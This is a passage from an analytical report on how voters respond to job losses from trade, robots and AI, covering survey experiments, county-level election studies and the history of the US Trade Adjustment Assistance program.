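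If voters mistakenly blame trade for jobs lost to automation, a government could benefit from being frank about the cause, because its trade policy would then get less of the blame. But some politicians want to blame foreigners. Baccini and colleagues note that Donald Trump threatened Carrier, Toyota and Harley-Davidson with consequences if they moved production out of the United States. A politician who offers tariffs as the remedy would lose the argument for them by admitting that automation caused the job losses. Ciobanu and van Spanje (2025) argue in *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad* that such shocks may increase support for a government. Whether an incumbent gains more by blaming automation or foreigners therefore depends partly on whether voters think the government let the foreign competition in or is defending them from it.

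### Prices and fairness

People also judge automation by what they get out of it. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. They varied what participants learned about a firm introducing labor-saving technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. A second read that there would be some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices, without figures. A third saw tables with specific numbers.

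Participants thought the firm's decision was fairer when they were told about its benefits, and fairest when those benefits were described vaguely. The researchers suggest that people who weren't given figures imagined larger net gains. That would favor an official who says only that AI will "create a lot of jobs." But vagueness had no effect on what people wanted the government to do. All three groups liked retraining best, and support for each policy was about the same across the groups.

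The researchers also varied each cost and benefit in the tables separately, a method called a conjoint experiment. Prices mattered most to participants, who were much more likely to call automation fair if it cut prices by 20 to 50 percent. They also cared about how many jobs would be lost. Officials defending AI have talked mainly about growth and new jobs, but this evidence suggests that promising cheaper goods would be more persuasive, if they could deliver them.

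*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, found much the same for generative AI in a survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Respondents reacted to price changes at least as strongly as to changes in employment. They preferred AI to offshoring, and the preference was strongest among Democrats.

That preference might not last. Magistro said in Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* that attitudes to AI were "still very malleable". Participants fell broadly into two groups: optimists, who leaned liberal and expected AI to improve workers' skills and create jobs, and pessimists, who leaned conservative and expected it to replace workers. The pessimists were more likely to want robot taxes and limits on immigration. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*,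 reports that the researchers worry politicians could easily exploit such divisions. A Republican government that promotes AI would then have more to fear from its own voters than from Democrats.

### Optimistic and pessimistic speeches

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues mentioned earlier comes closest to testing official messaging. Just before the 2024 US election, they compared optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements by a fictitious politician in the United States, Germany and Italy. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

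| | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic statement | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced statement | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic statement | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The optimistic statement slightly lowered demand for intervention, and only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand. These are the people a government would most want to reassure.

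But when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. By then Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had fallen, and these events may have outweighed the effect of reading three paragraphs by an invented politician. Real officials can repeat their message, but they also have opponents who dispute it.

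Battiston and colleagues infer that politicians are rational to avoid the subject. Populist parties look for issues that push voters to extremes, but these speeches drew people toward the middle. Pessimistic speeches raised general demand for intervention, but they increased support for redistribution, the center-left's usual offer, only about as much as the optimistic speech did. Since nobody knows who will lose most from AI in the long run, parties also do not know which voters to appeal to.

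This is a plausible explanation for the silence, but the petition results support it only partly. The pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce willingness to sign, so a politician who warned about job losses would have increased demand for action without making people less willing to act. Signing a petition is also a poor substitute for voting. Although 45 percent of those who read no statement were willing to sign, only about 3 percent of all participants signed on the petition website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

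The experiment's most important omission for the theory of blame avoidance is that it did not measure support for the politician speaking. A voter who hears a warning might want more government intervention and also think better of the politician who gave it. The political damage from giving a warning (A in the earlier model) therefore remains unknown.

### When the threatened job is one's own

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people to think about somebody else's job. The readers in Ladreit's experiment became more worried about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not about its effect on their own. This may largely explain why their policy preferences stayed the same.

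In *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) found experimentally that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched videos of language models doing the core task of their occupation. The videos affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

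Losing a job is a much bigger event than watching a video about it. It lasts for months and, survey evidence suggests, takes away more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026), which surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, found that only about a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. A fifth would have kept working even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, company or status showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system was rigged. This is a correlation, but it suggests that experiments with imagined layoffs may underestimate the anger that real ones would cause.

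The experiments could also exaggerate the anger, because they tell every reader exactly what caused the layoff, which real workers may never find out.

### Excuses and accepting blame

Once voters are angry, an official has to explain what happened. An excuse denies some or all responsibility for a bad outcome, while a justification accepts responsibility but defends the decision. "Employers are doing this, not us" would be an excuse, and "we encouraged AI because it will make the country richer" would be a justification.

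Kathleen McGraw tested twelve such explanations in *Avoiding Blame* (1990), using a fictional assemblyman who had voted for a budget bill. Explanations that pointed to past or future outcomes were effective, and people's reactions did not differ significantly by sex, ideology or party. Each participant judged three explanations as if they were independent, which McGraw admitted was not ideal, but the basic results held when each person judged only one. In *Managing Blame* (1991), McGraw argued that theories of elections were incomplete unless they accounted for how officials shape people's understanding of bad events.

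If McGraw's results carry over to layoffs, an official could reduce the political damage by promising that new jobs will come later. A government that expects to explain job losses successfully has less reason to hide them.

Miller and Reeves tested a cruder choice, between accepting blame and blaming others. They described real and invented government crises to a nationally representative US panel and to paid volunteers recruited online. The executive in each story accepted blame, blamed others or made a statement that did not mention blame. Blaming others either damaged the executive's standing or had no effect on it. Accepting blame helped, mainly by making the executive look like a stronger leader, and the benefit held regardless of party or the severity of the crisis.

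This finding fits poorly with the theory that politicians avoid blame because doing so benefits them. Miller and Reeves conclude that executives are better off without a crisis, so hiding a problem could still benefit them if nobody ever discovered it. But the finding suggests that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained little by blaming technology companies for the backlash against AI.

Layoffs are only loosely comparable, however, because voters can see why the executive might be responsible for a governmental crisis. A president who takes the blame when a private company replaces its clerks with software may seem noble or merely puzzling. A closer test would show people a minister denying AI job losses, reveal the losses, and then compare support for that minister with support for one who had warned of them.

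### Polls on government plans and responsibility

Polls show how much trust officials start with, though they cannot isolate causes as experiments do. In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans whether they were concerned about the government not having a plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Seventy-nine percent were concerned and 16 percent were not, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*.

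The figure measures concern that the government lacks a plan, which people can feel without being sure that it lacks one. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* missed this distinction when it introduced the result by saying that very few people believed the government had a plan.

Fifty-six percent of participants were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 percent were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing one for any reason, so some participants were probably reacting to the mention of AI in the wording of the question. The same reaction may have inflated the 79 percent figure.

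In a separate survey of 2,716 people, 67 percent distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26 percent trusted them. Officials may therefore struggle to reassure people, although the question did not distinguish distrust of politicians from distrust of executives.

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology research institute in Washington, calls the poll a Democratic Party messaging document. It objects that participants had to choose between helping workers and letting companies profit while eliminating jobs, as though no policy could benefit both. It also objects to an advertising script that claimed AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis.

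These criticisms are fair. Blue Rose Research also tested which videos increased support for Democrats, so it had a partisan interest in finding messages that worked. The false choice affects the result on responsibility, where 55 percent said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates. People who wanted companies to pay but did not object to unlimited profits had no suitable answer.

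The criticisms apply less to the 79 percent figure, because that question did not force a choice between workers and companies. ITIF also accuses the pollsters of using loaded language about a "rigged" economy before measuring people's views. But Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in December 2025, in a different survey from the March questions about jobs.

A less partisan source reports broadly similar views. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March, 17 percent expected AI's impact to be positive and 42 percent negative. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, according to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026). That question was about regulation rather than jobs, so it cannot confirm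 the 79 percent figure, but the answers suggest that a politician of either party could call for more action on AI without offending most of their own voters.

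## Election results after trade shocks and robot adoption

People in survey experiments react to imagined layoffs. To learn how people vote after real ones, researchers compare election results between places where imports or robots threatened many jobs and places where they threatened few.

### From a national shock to a local one

Customs records give imports for the whole country, not for each county. Researchers therefore estimate how hard a rise in imports hit each area from the industries the area already had:

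exposure = sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in competing imports)

Researchers usually measure the rise in an industry's imports as a share of what the country spends on that industry's products. Suppose a quarter of workers in each of two counties, Oak and Wing, have factory jobs. Oak's factories mostly make furniture, and Wing's mostly make aircraft parts. Chinese furniture imports then rise by an amount equal to 20 percent of the US furniture market, while imports of aircraft parts stay the same.

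| | Oak County | Wing County |
|---|---|---|
| Workers making furniture | 20% | 5% |
| Workers making aircraft parts | 5% | 20% |
| Exposure | 0.20 × 20 = 4 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 |
| Rise in Republican vote share | 5 points | 2 points |

Oak has three more points of exposure than Wing, and its Republican vote share rose by three points more, so the estimated effect is one point of vote share per point of exposure. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of areas and adjust for differences such as age, race and education. They often also adjust for the total share of factory jobs, because factory towns may be changing politically for other reasons. Oak and Wing have the same number of factory workers and differ only in what those workers make.

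Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more. During a housing boom, furniture imports and Oak's furniture factories might both grow, and a simple comparison would make imports look harmless. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, addressed this by using China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan. An American housing boom would not make Australians buy more Chinese furniture. If Chinese furniture sales jump in all of these countries at once, the cause is probably in China, where factories were becoming more productive. The researchers used only the part of the rise in US imports that this pattern predicted.

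The comparison between Oak and Wing measures how much more the vote shifted in exposed places, so officials can't use it to tell how many votes a government lost in total. If the Democrats had also lost two points in every county in the country because of anger about closed factories, the comparison would be the same.

### Punishing the government or helping a party

Voters hurt by job losses might turn against whoever is in power, or toward a particular party regardless of who is in power. Only the first response gives every incumbent the same reason to play down job losses. If layoffs helped Republicans whichever party held office, a Democratic president would have much more reason than a Republican one to play them down.

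A single election often cannot show whether voters turned against the incumbent party or toward a particular party. The Loop's *How trade matters for political outcomes* mentions evidence that US regions losing international competitiveness turned away from the incumbent party in 2016. The incumbents were Democrats, so those regions also turned toward the Republicans, which fits either explanation. Telling the two apart requires elections held under presidents of different parties.

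*Winners and Losers in International Trade* (2017), by Bradford Jensen, Dennis Quinn and Stephen Weymouth, examines how trade affects votes for the president's party, whichever party that is. The president's party tends to win counties with many highly skilled service jobs, which trade seldom destroys, according to Georgetown University, where all three taught. It does worse where low-skilled manufacturing is concentrated. This is the most direct evidence that voters punish incumbents for trade losses, and Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election supports the same conclusion. The 2017 results also suggest that an incumbent can gain from trade where it creates jobs. A president might therefore want to talk about trade in places like Seattle and avoid the subject in mill towns.

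Members of Congress seem to have escaped this punishment, at least for a while. Autor and colleagues report a finding by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall that, through the 2008 election, representatives from districts exposed to Chinese imports were no more likely than others to lose their seats or face a primary challenge. They did vote for more protectionist trade bills, which may have saved them, or voters may have held the president responsible for trade.

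### Imports from China

Autor and colleagues compared districts at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with districts at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed districts. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 23 points.

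The Republican share of the vote did not rise with it. The estimated change is a drop of about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can decide the winner, and lost some in districts they held safely. Turnout rose 2.6 points more in the heavily exposed districts.

Greater exposure did not help either party win House seats until 2010, when Republicans gained in exposed districts. They kept that advantage through 2016. All four elections took place under Barack Obama, a Democrat, so the gains could reflect anger at his party. But if exposed voters were only punishing the president's party, Republicans should have lost seats in the same districts under George W. Bush, and there is no clear sign that they did. The lack of an effect in the earliest elections is less informative,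 because much of the rise in imports was still to come.

The presidential results are a better test. Autor and colleagues compared 2000 with 2008, when Bush was leaving office, and found that the Republican share rose by about 0.9 points more in heavily exposed counties. Voters punishing the president's party would have moved away from Republicans. By 2016 the difference was about one point. Both estimates fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive".

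Autor and colleagues chose the 2000, 2008 and 2016 elections because no sitting president was running. Presidents who run again usually do better than other candidates from their party, which would have complicated the comparison. But the results therefore cannot show whether voters punish a president who is on the ballot. Che and colleagues pooled the presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 and found that exposure to trade with China hurt Republican candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that the two analyses cover different periods and that Che's includes elections in which a president was seeking another term. Because of this disagreement, it is uncertain which party gained from Chinese imports before 2010.

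The effect also varied with voters' race and ethnicity. Overall, exposed districts became 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican between 2002 and 2016, a result driven by counties where most adults were non-Hispanic whites. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by 21.5 percentage points. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes chance findings more likely. If the pattern is real, though, job losses threaten moderates more than politicians at either end of the spectrum, even within the same party.

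### NAFTA and a lasting change of party

Voters' reaction to NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, is clearer. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024) found in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* that voters in the counties most vulnerable to Mexican competition turned away from the Democrats, whose president, Bill Clinton, had promoted the agreement.

The American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) counts a county as vulnerable if, in 1990, many of its workers made goods that Mexico was good at exporting and that US tariffs still protected. Textile and clothing towns in the South were typical. By 2000, total employment in the most vulnerable quarter of counties had fallen by roughly 6 percent compared with the least vulnerable quarter. Few people moved away. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before 1993, which makes it more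 likely that NAFTA caused the difference.

The most vulnerable counties had been the most Democratic in the country. By the early 2000s, they had moved about five points toward the Republicans relative to the least vulnerable counties, according to the 2022 working version of the paper. That shift would have given Republicans a lead of more than ten points in a county that had been evenly split, because each vote that switches sides changes the lead by two.

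The estimate shrinks when the researchers allow for separate political trends in counties with fewer college graduates. This is a serious problem, since such counties were drifting toward the Republicans for many reasons. Choi and colleagues respond with surveys of individuals. From 1986 to 1992, Americans who wanted limits on imports were more likely to be Democrats. By 1996 that difference had disappeared, even after the researchers accounted for education, race, religion and views on abortion. Among people surveyed in both 1992 and 1994, many protectionists moved toward the Republicans.

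Many of those voters left the Democrats before NAFTA could have cost them a job. They were apparently reacting to Clinton's signing of the agreement, or to what they feared would follow, and not only to layoffs. Some historians argue that many white Democrats had long agreed with Republicans about guns and abortion but stayed with their party because it protected their jobs from imports. Once a Democratic president signed NAFTA, they had less reason to stay. The shift was indeed larger among whites and social conservatives. A technology that neither party had promised to stop would not drive voters from their party in the same way.

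Gavin Wright, who co-wrote the paper, described two effects to the American Economic Association. People who followed politics were furious at once, and some stayed home or voted Republican in protest. Others came to think of themselves as Republicans more slowly, as the economic damage spread. The vulnerable counties were still voting Republican in 2004, when the president was a Republican, so what may have begun as punishment of Clinton had become a long-term gain for the other party. An official who considered only the next election would have underestimated the political damage.

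### Robots and the radical right

The best-known European evidence on automation concerns individuals, because a robot can make one worker redundant and another more valuable in the same town. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was installing robots. Using a person's current job would have been misleading, because a welder who was replaced by a robot and became a night guard would appear to be safe from robots.

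Their data cover 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. People with greater exposure to robot adoption supported the radical right more, even after accounting for globalization, traditional values and hostility to immigrants. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), also found that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

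Any government has reason to worry about the dissatisfaction, but the votes are harder to interpret. Radical-right parties spent most of this period in opposition, so someone angry with every established party might have voted for them either to reject the government or to support their program.

Colantone sees one advantage of robots over imports. He told Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of entire industrial districts, but that the firms that adopt robots are successful and produce wealth that could pay for redistribution. A government facing losses from automation would have growing firms to tax, though it might not have the votes to tax them.

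Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied the local-industry method to US robot adoption instead of imports. They measured how many robots per thousand workers each industry added between 2011 and 2015, and estimated each local area's increase from its mix of industries. They compared Donald Trump's share of the vote in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012.

In the simplest comparison, the Republican share rose by 1.33 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. Adjusting for population, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states reduces the difference to about 0.4 points. This is still unlikely to be chance, but it is small next to the average county's shift of 5.9 points toward the Republicans. The data leave out software, which is a closer parallel to AI than robots are.

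Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had not grown in the years before the election. Autor and colleagues calculated that she would have won the same three states if the rise in Chinese imports had been half as large. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes from almost any cause could have been decisive. The calculations are therefore better evidence that the election was close than that robots or imports had a large political effect.

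The American results look less like a general punishment of incumbents once they are set beside the party of the president at the time.

| Election and type of exposure | President's party | Exposed areas moved toward | Fits punishment of the president's party | Fits gains for one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s, NAFTA | Democratic | Republicans | Yes | Yes |
| 2004, NAFTA (compared with 1992) | Republican | Republicans | No | Yes |
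| 2008, Chinese imports (compared with 2000) | Republican | Republicans | No | Yes |
| House elections from 2010 to 2016, Chinese imports | Democratic | Republicans | Yes | Yes |
| 2016, robots (compared with 2012) | Democratic | Republicans | Yes | Yes |

The two comparisons that end under a Republican president both favor the explanation that job losses helped the Republicans. They do not refute Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth, since voters may punish incumbents a little in each election while also moving toward the Republicans over twenty years. But on this record, a Republican administration would have less reason than a Democratic one to fear job losses.

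### AI hiring and the 2024 election

AI may affect elections differently from trade shocks and robots. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that faster growth in a county's demand for AI skills between 2020 and 2024 increased the Democrats' share of its vote.

The researchers searched millions of online job advertisements for AI-related skills and measured how AI's share of vacancies changed in each occupation. They then weighted these changes by the share of each county's workers in each occupation in about 2009. A typical increase in this measure, roughly 0.1 percentage points of all vacancies, was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher. The analysis covers 2,715 counties and adjusts for earlier exposure to robots, Chinese imports and the pandemic. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020,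 before companies used AI widely, and report that the results supported their interpretation.

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. Moderate voters may have rewarded the party in power for a stronger local job market. This seems to have been the main influence in Republican strongholds, where the estimated gain was about five points. In Democratic strongholds, the gain was about two points and the share of university graduates grew, so some of the gain probably came from newcomers who already leaned left rather than from residents changing their minds.

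The effect is surprisingly large. A very small rise in AI job advertisements would have been enough to cancel the whole fall in the Democrats' national vote share between 2020 and 2024, which was about three points. Places that attract AI employers also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and some of those differences may have limited the Democrats' losses in 2024.

More importantly for officials' incentives, the study uses job advertisements, which measure hiring but not job losses. If a county gained fifty machine-learning engineers and lost two hundred clerks, only the engineers would appear in the data. The findings are therefore not evidence that voters would forgive layoffs caused by AI. If anything, they give a government a reason to talk about AI jobs, as the Trump administration has done with data centers.

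The Democrats held the presidency in 2024, so the result could mean that AI hiring helps incumbents or that it helps the left. The 2026 midterms, held under a Republican president, could help distinguish the two explanations. If AI hiring helps whoever governs, Republicans should have done relatively well where it grew fastest. The test would be imperfect because Antoniades and colleagues expect the effect mainly in presidential elections, when more moderates vote. They also cite a 2025 study by Inglese suggesting that AI may move young people's preferences to the left, which would support the explanation that AI hiring helps the left.

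### Votes lost to layoffs and votes saved by silence

These studies all compare job losses or hiring with votes. They do not measure what officials said in between, so they can explain why officials might want to play down losses but do not show that doing so works.

A plant closure might cost the president's party three points in a county whether the president had warned of it, denied the risk or said nothing, in which case silence would save no votes. To show that silence works, researchers would need to compare places equally exposed to closures where officials had told voters different things, and find that the government lost fewer votes where it had said less. National messages make this difficult, because voters in every county hear the same president.

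Research on how trade affected US voting is more divided about the opening to China than about NAFTA, and Choi and colleagues suspect that publicity explains the difference. They counted how much time the evening news on the three main US television networks gave to trade, imports and jobs. Between the 1980s and 2005, coverage rose substantially on all three networks only in 1992 and 1993, during the fight over NAFTA. The opening to China involved more imports but received much less attention.

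The comparison offers only limited encouragement to an official who hopes to keep job losses out of the news. Clinton's administration campaigned hard for NAFTA and promised new jobs, while Ross Perot warned of a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went south. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of a loud public argument. Officials also did not arrange the lack of attention to China. Choi and colleagues think the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the wars that followed may have crowded trade out of the news.

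## Trade Adjustment Assistance: whom it reached and how it lost support

A government that expects job losses can promise to help the people who lose their jobs instead of playing the losses down. The United States did this in 1962 when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The program took new applicants for 60 years but did not reach many of the workers it was meant to help, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

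### Kennedy's bargain

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers. In 1954, as a member of a trade commission that President Dwight Eisenhower had set up, he proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The commission rejected his idea by 16 votes to 1, according to Leibenluft, but John F. Kennedy, then a first-term senator, soon introduced a similar bill.

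President Kennedy wanted European countries to cut their tariffs along with the United States. One obstacle was the "escape clause" in US trade law, which let a president restore protection if a tariff cut had injured an American industry. Richardson (1980), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974*, counts 41 cases between 1947 and 1962 in which the US Tariff Commission found such an injury or split evenly. Presidents used the clause in 15. European governments had little reason to bargain for tariff cuts that might not last, so Kennedy proposed making the clause harder to use. To win over Congress, he offered aid to displaced workers instead.

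Organized labor accepted the exchange. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told senators that adjustment assistance was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole". The quotation appears in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a detailed history by the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency.

The program promised generous aid. Unemployment insurance generally ran out after 26 weeks. With the new allowance added, a displaced worker could receive up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks while in training. The government would also pay for the training and help with the cost of moving to a job elsewhere.

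### Six years without an approval

Nobody received any of this money until the end of 1969. The Tariff Commission approved none of the applications filed in the first six years. Leibenluft counts 26 of them and Richardson six, but the larger count may include applications from companies, which had their own version of the program.

The main obstacle was the legal test of cause. Workers had to prove that rising imports had cost them their jobs and that imports had risen "in major part" because of tariff cuts the United States had granted in trade agreements. According to Richardson, the commission at first took "major" to mean the single most important cause.

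Suppose a shoe factory's sales fall by 100,000 pairs. Imports account for 40,000 of the lost sales, a change in fashion for 35,000 and a new American competitor for 25,000. Imports are the largest cause. But if half of the rise in imports came from tariff cuts and the rest from cheaper foreign production, the tariff cuts account for 20,000 pairs, fewer than either fashion or the American competitor, so the workers would get nothing.

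Leibenluft also blames Congress, which tightened the wording during negotiations, and the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses, which did little once the law had passed. To receive aid, workers needed certification, an official finding that trade had caused their layoff. The commission began to read the law less strictly in 1969, but by 1975 the government had certified only about 54,000 workers.

### From 81 percent to 14

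Congress loosened the test in the Trade Act of 1974. Workers no longer had to link their layoff to a tariff cut. Instead, they had to show that their employer's sales or production had fallen, that the employer had laid off or threatened to lay off a significant number of people, and that imports had "contributed importantly" to both. The shoe factory's workers would now qualify. Congress also raised the allowance and moved decisions from the Tariff Commission to the Labor Department, which had 60 days to make each one.

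Between 1975 and 1981 the department certified more than 1.3 million workers, about half of them in fiscal year 1980, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Fiscal year | Workers applying | Workers certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 215,000 | 140,000 | 65% |
| 1980 | 841,000 | 685,000 | 81% |
| 1981 | 355,000 | 51,000 | 14% |
| 1982 | 158,000 | 19,000 | 12% |
| 1986 | 168,000 | 93,000 | 55% |

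Car workers made up about 592,000 of the 1980 total. Car imports were rising fast and layoffs were widespread, but the Carter administration also chose to be generous to car workers in an election year. Spending reached $1.6 billion.

Most of that money did not go to displaced workers, as this report uses the term. Surveys from the period found that about two-thirds of recipients of the allowance eventually returned to their old jobs. Because the program aided workers on temporary layoff, it was an obvious target for spending cuts when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Congress agreed to lower the allowance to the level of unemployment insurance and to pay it only after that insurance ran out.

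The approval rate fell from 81 percent to 14 percent in a year, although the test for certification stayed the same. Congress passed a slight tightening but repealed it before it took effect. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that the Labor Department had begun rejecting borderline petitions it would once have approved, and for a time an assistant secretary personally reviewed every petition that covered 50 or more workers.

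The department offered another explanation, that many of the 1981 petitions came from car dealers and parts makers, who did not qualify. The Office of Technology Assessment found that only about 700 dealership workers had applied, and that the department had turned down workers at final assembly plants and parts plants at the same rate, 78 percent. The change therefore came mainly from how officials applied the law. But fiscal year 1981 included almost four months under Carter, so not all of the change was Reagan's doing.

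### Extensions and reversals

From the 1990s, Congress expanded the program when presidents needed votes for trade legislation. The law that put NAFTA into effect added workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, soon after China joined the World Trade Organization, Democrats in Congress insisted on a larger program in return for renewing the president's authority to negotiate trade deals. The expanded program covered workers who made components as well as those who made finished goods, and it helped pay for health insurance. It also offered workers aged 50 or over wage insurance on a trial basis, temporarily paying part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one.

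The 2009 stimulus law expanded the program more than any change since the 1970s. It admitted service workers for the first time and paid allowances for up to two and a half years to people in training. About 280,000 workers were certified in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. Both the recession and the new rules raised the number.

Service workers, such as those in call centers, lost their eligibility in 2014. They regained it in 2015, according to a history by the USITC, the successor to the Tariff Commission. They lost it again in 2021.

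### From layoff to payment

GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) describes, step by step, how the program's rules in the mid-2000s could leave a worker without benefits even when Congress was trying to make the program effective.

The process began with a petition for a group of laid-off workers, which the employer, a union, a state agency or any three of the workers could file if they knew the program existed. According to a 1977 GAO report, unions had filed 80 percent of petitions, although they represented only about 35 percent of manufacturing workers. In the 1980s, tens of thousands of people lost semiconductor and computer jobs in Santa Clara County, California, where managers of the general program for displaced workers knew little or nothing about TAA. Nobody counted the workers whose layoffs never led to a petition, so the number the program missed at this step is unknown.

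The Labor Department then investigated, typically by contacting the company, surveying its customers and looking at industry data. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2006 it received about 8,100 petitions, dropped roughly 900 before investigating them and certified about two-thirds of the rest. The most common reason for denial in 2006, given in 44 percent of denials, was that the workers did not make an "article", meaning a physical product. Until that year, the department counted software as an article only if it came on a disc.

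The requirement that imports compete with the worker's own product had equally odd results. In the 1980s, shoe workers could qualify but workers who made rubber heels for the same shoes could not, because nobody was importing the heels separately. If a factory made toasters and waffle irons and only the toasters faced foreign competition, its closure would entitle only the workers who made toasters to aid. The 2002 law helped some suppliers, but they accounted for just 7 percent of the petitions certified over the next few years. Workers appealed only 16 percent of denials and won about a third of those appeals, so some of the unappealed denials were probably also mistakes.

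Delay was the worst problem in the 1970s. The average worker waited 14 to 16 months after a layoff for the first payment, by which time 50 to 70 percent were back at work. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974* (1978) found that payments in New England were usually late and often inaccurate, and that workers rarely used the employment services. By the mid-2000s the Labor Department had 40 days from receiving a petition to decide it, and took 32 on average, but a petition could arrive long after the layoff. *TAA Reform Is Not Enough*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a GAO review of five manufacturing sites. At four of them, most of the laid-off workers had found new jobs before the review began. Some may not have needed help, while others may have taken worse jobs because they could not wait.

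After a certification, the state had to get a list of workers from the employer and write to each one. This step could also go wrong, as it did in 1983, when officials told certified steelworkers in western Pennsylvania that there was no money for their allowances, even though the law guaranteed payment. When some applied again more than a year later, officials told them their eligibility had expired, and they had to appeal to get it back.

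To keep receiving income support after unemployment insurance ran out, a worker generally had to enroll in training within 16 weeks of the layoff or 8 weeks of the certification, whichever was later. A worker laid off on March 1 whose group was certified on May 1 would have until June 26. If the certification had come two weeks earlier, the deadline would have been June 21, 16 weeks after the layoff. State officials told GAO that workers often did not know which date applied. About three-quarters of states said that workers at least occasionally missed the deadline and lost the extra support.

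Counseling might have helped, but states could not spend TAA training money on it. In one state, a single case manager covered three counties and about 1,000 workers.

Many workers who could have enrolled chose not to. Training meant living for months on an allowance no higher than unemployment benefits, and some states reported that people needed to get back to work. Wage insurance suited people who wanted a job at once, but only about 3,200 joined in 2006. Applicants had to be at least 50 and find a new job within 26 weeks of the layoff, and in at least one case the certification arrived after that deadline.

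### How many people it reached

Trade Adjustment Assistance certifications covered about 400,000 workers from 2004 to 2006. States recorded about 125,000 training enrollments over the same period, or about three for every ten eligible workers.

Leibenluft compares the 130,000 with an estimate that Chinese imports destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs. That makes the program look smaller than it was, because it compares one year of certifications with many years of job losses. The estimate from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues described earlier is 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or about 170,000 to 200,000 a year. The number of workers certified each year was two-thirds to four-fifths of those annual losses, and the number entering training was between a fifth and a quarter.

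Even these shares overstate the program's reach. Certifications covered workers who lost jobs to imports from any country or because their plant moved abroad, not only those who lost jobs to China. They also covered few of the workers at suppliers and local businesses included in the larger estimate. If imports closed a furniture factory and its workers stopped eating at a nearby diner, a cook laid off from the diner could not apply.

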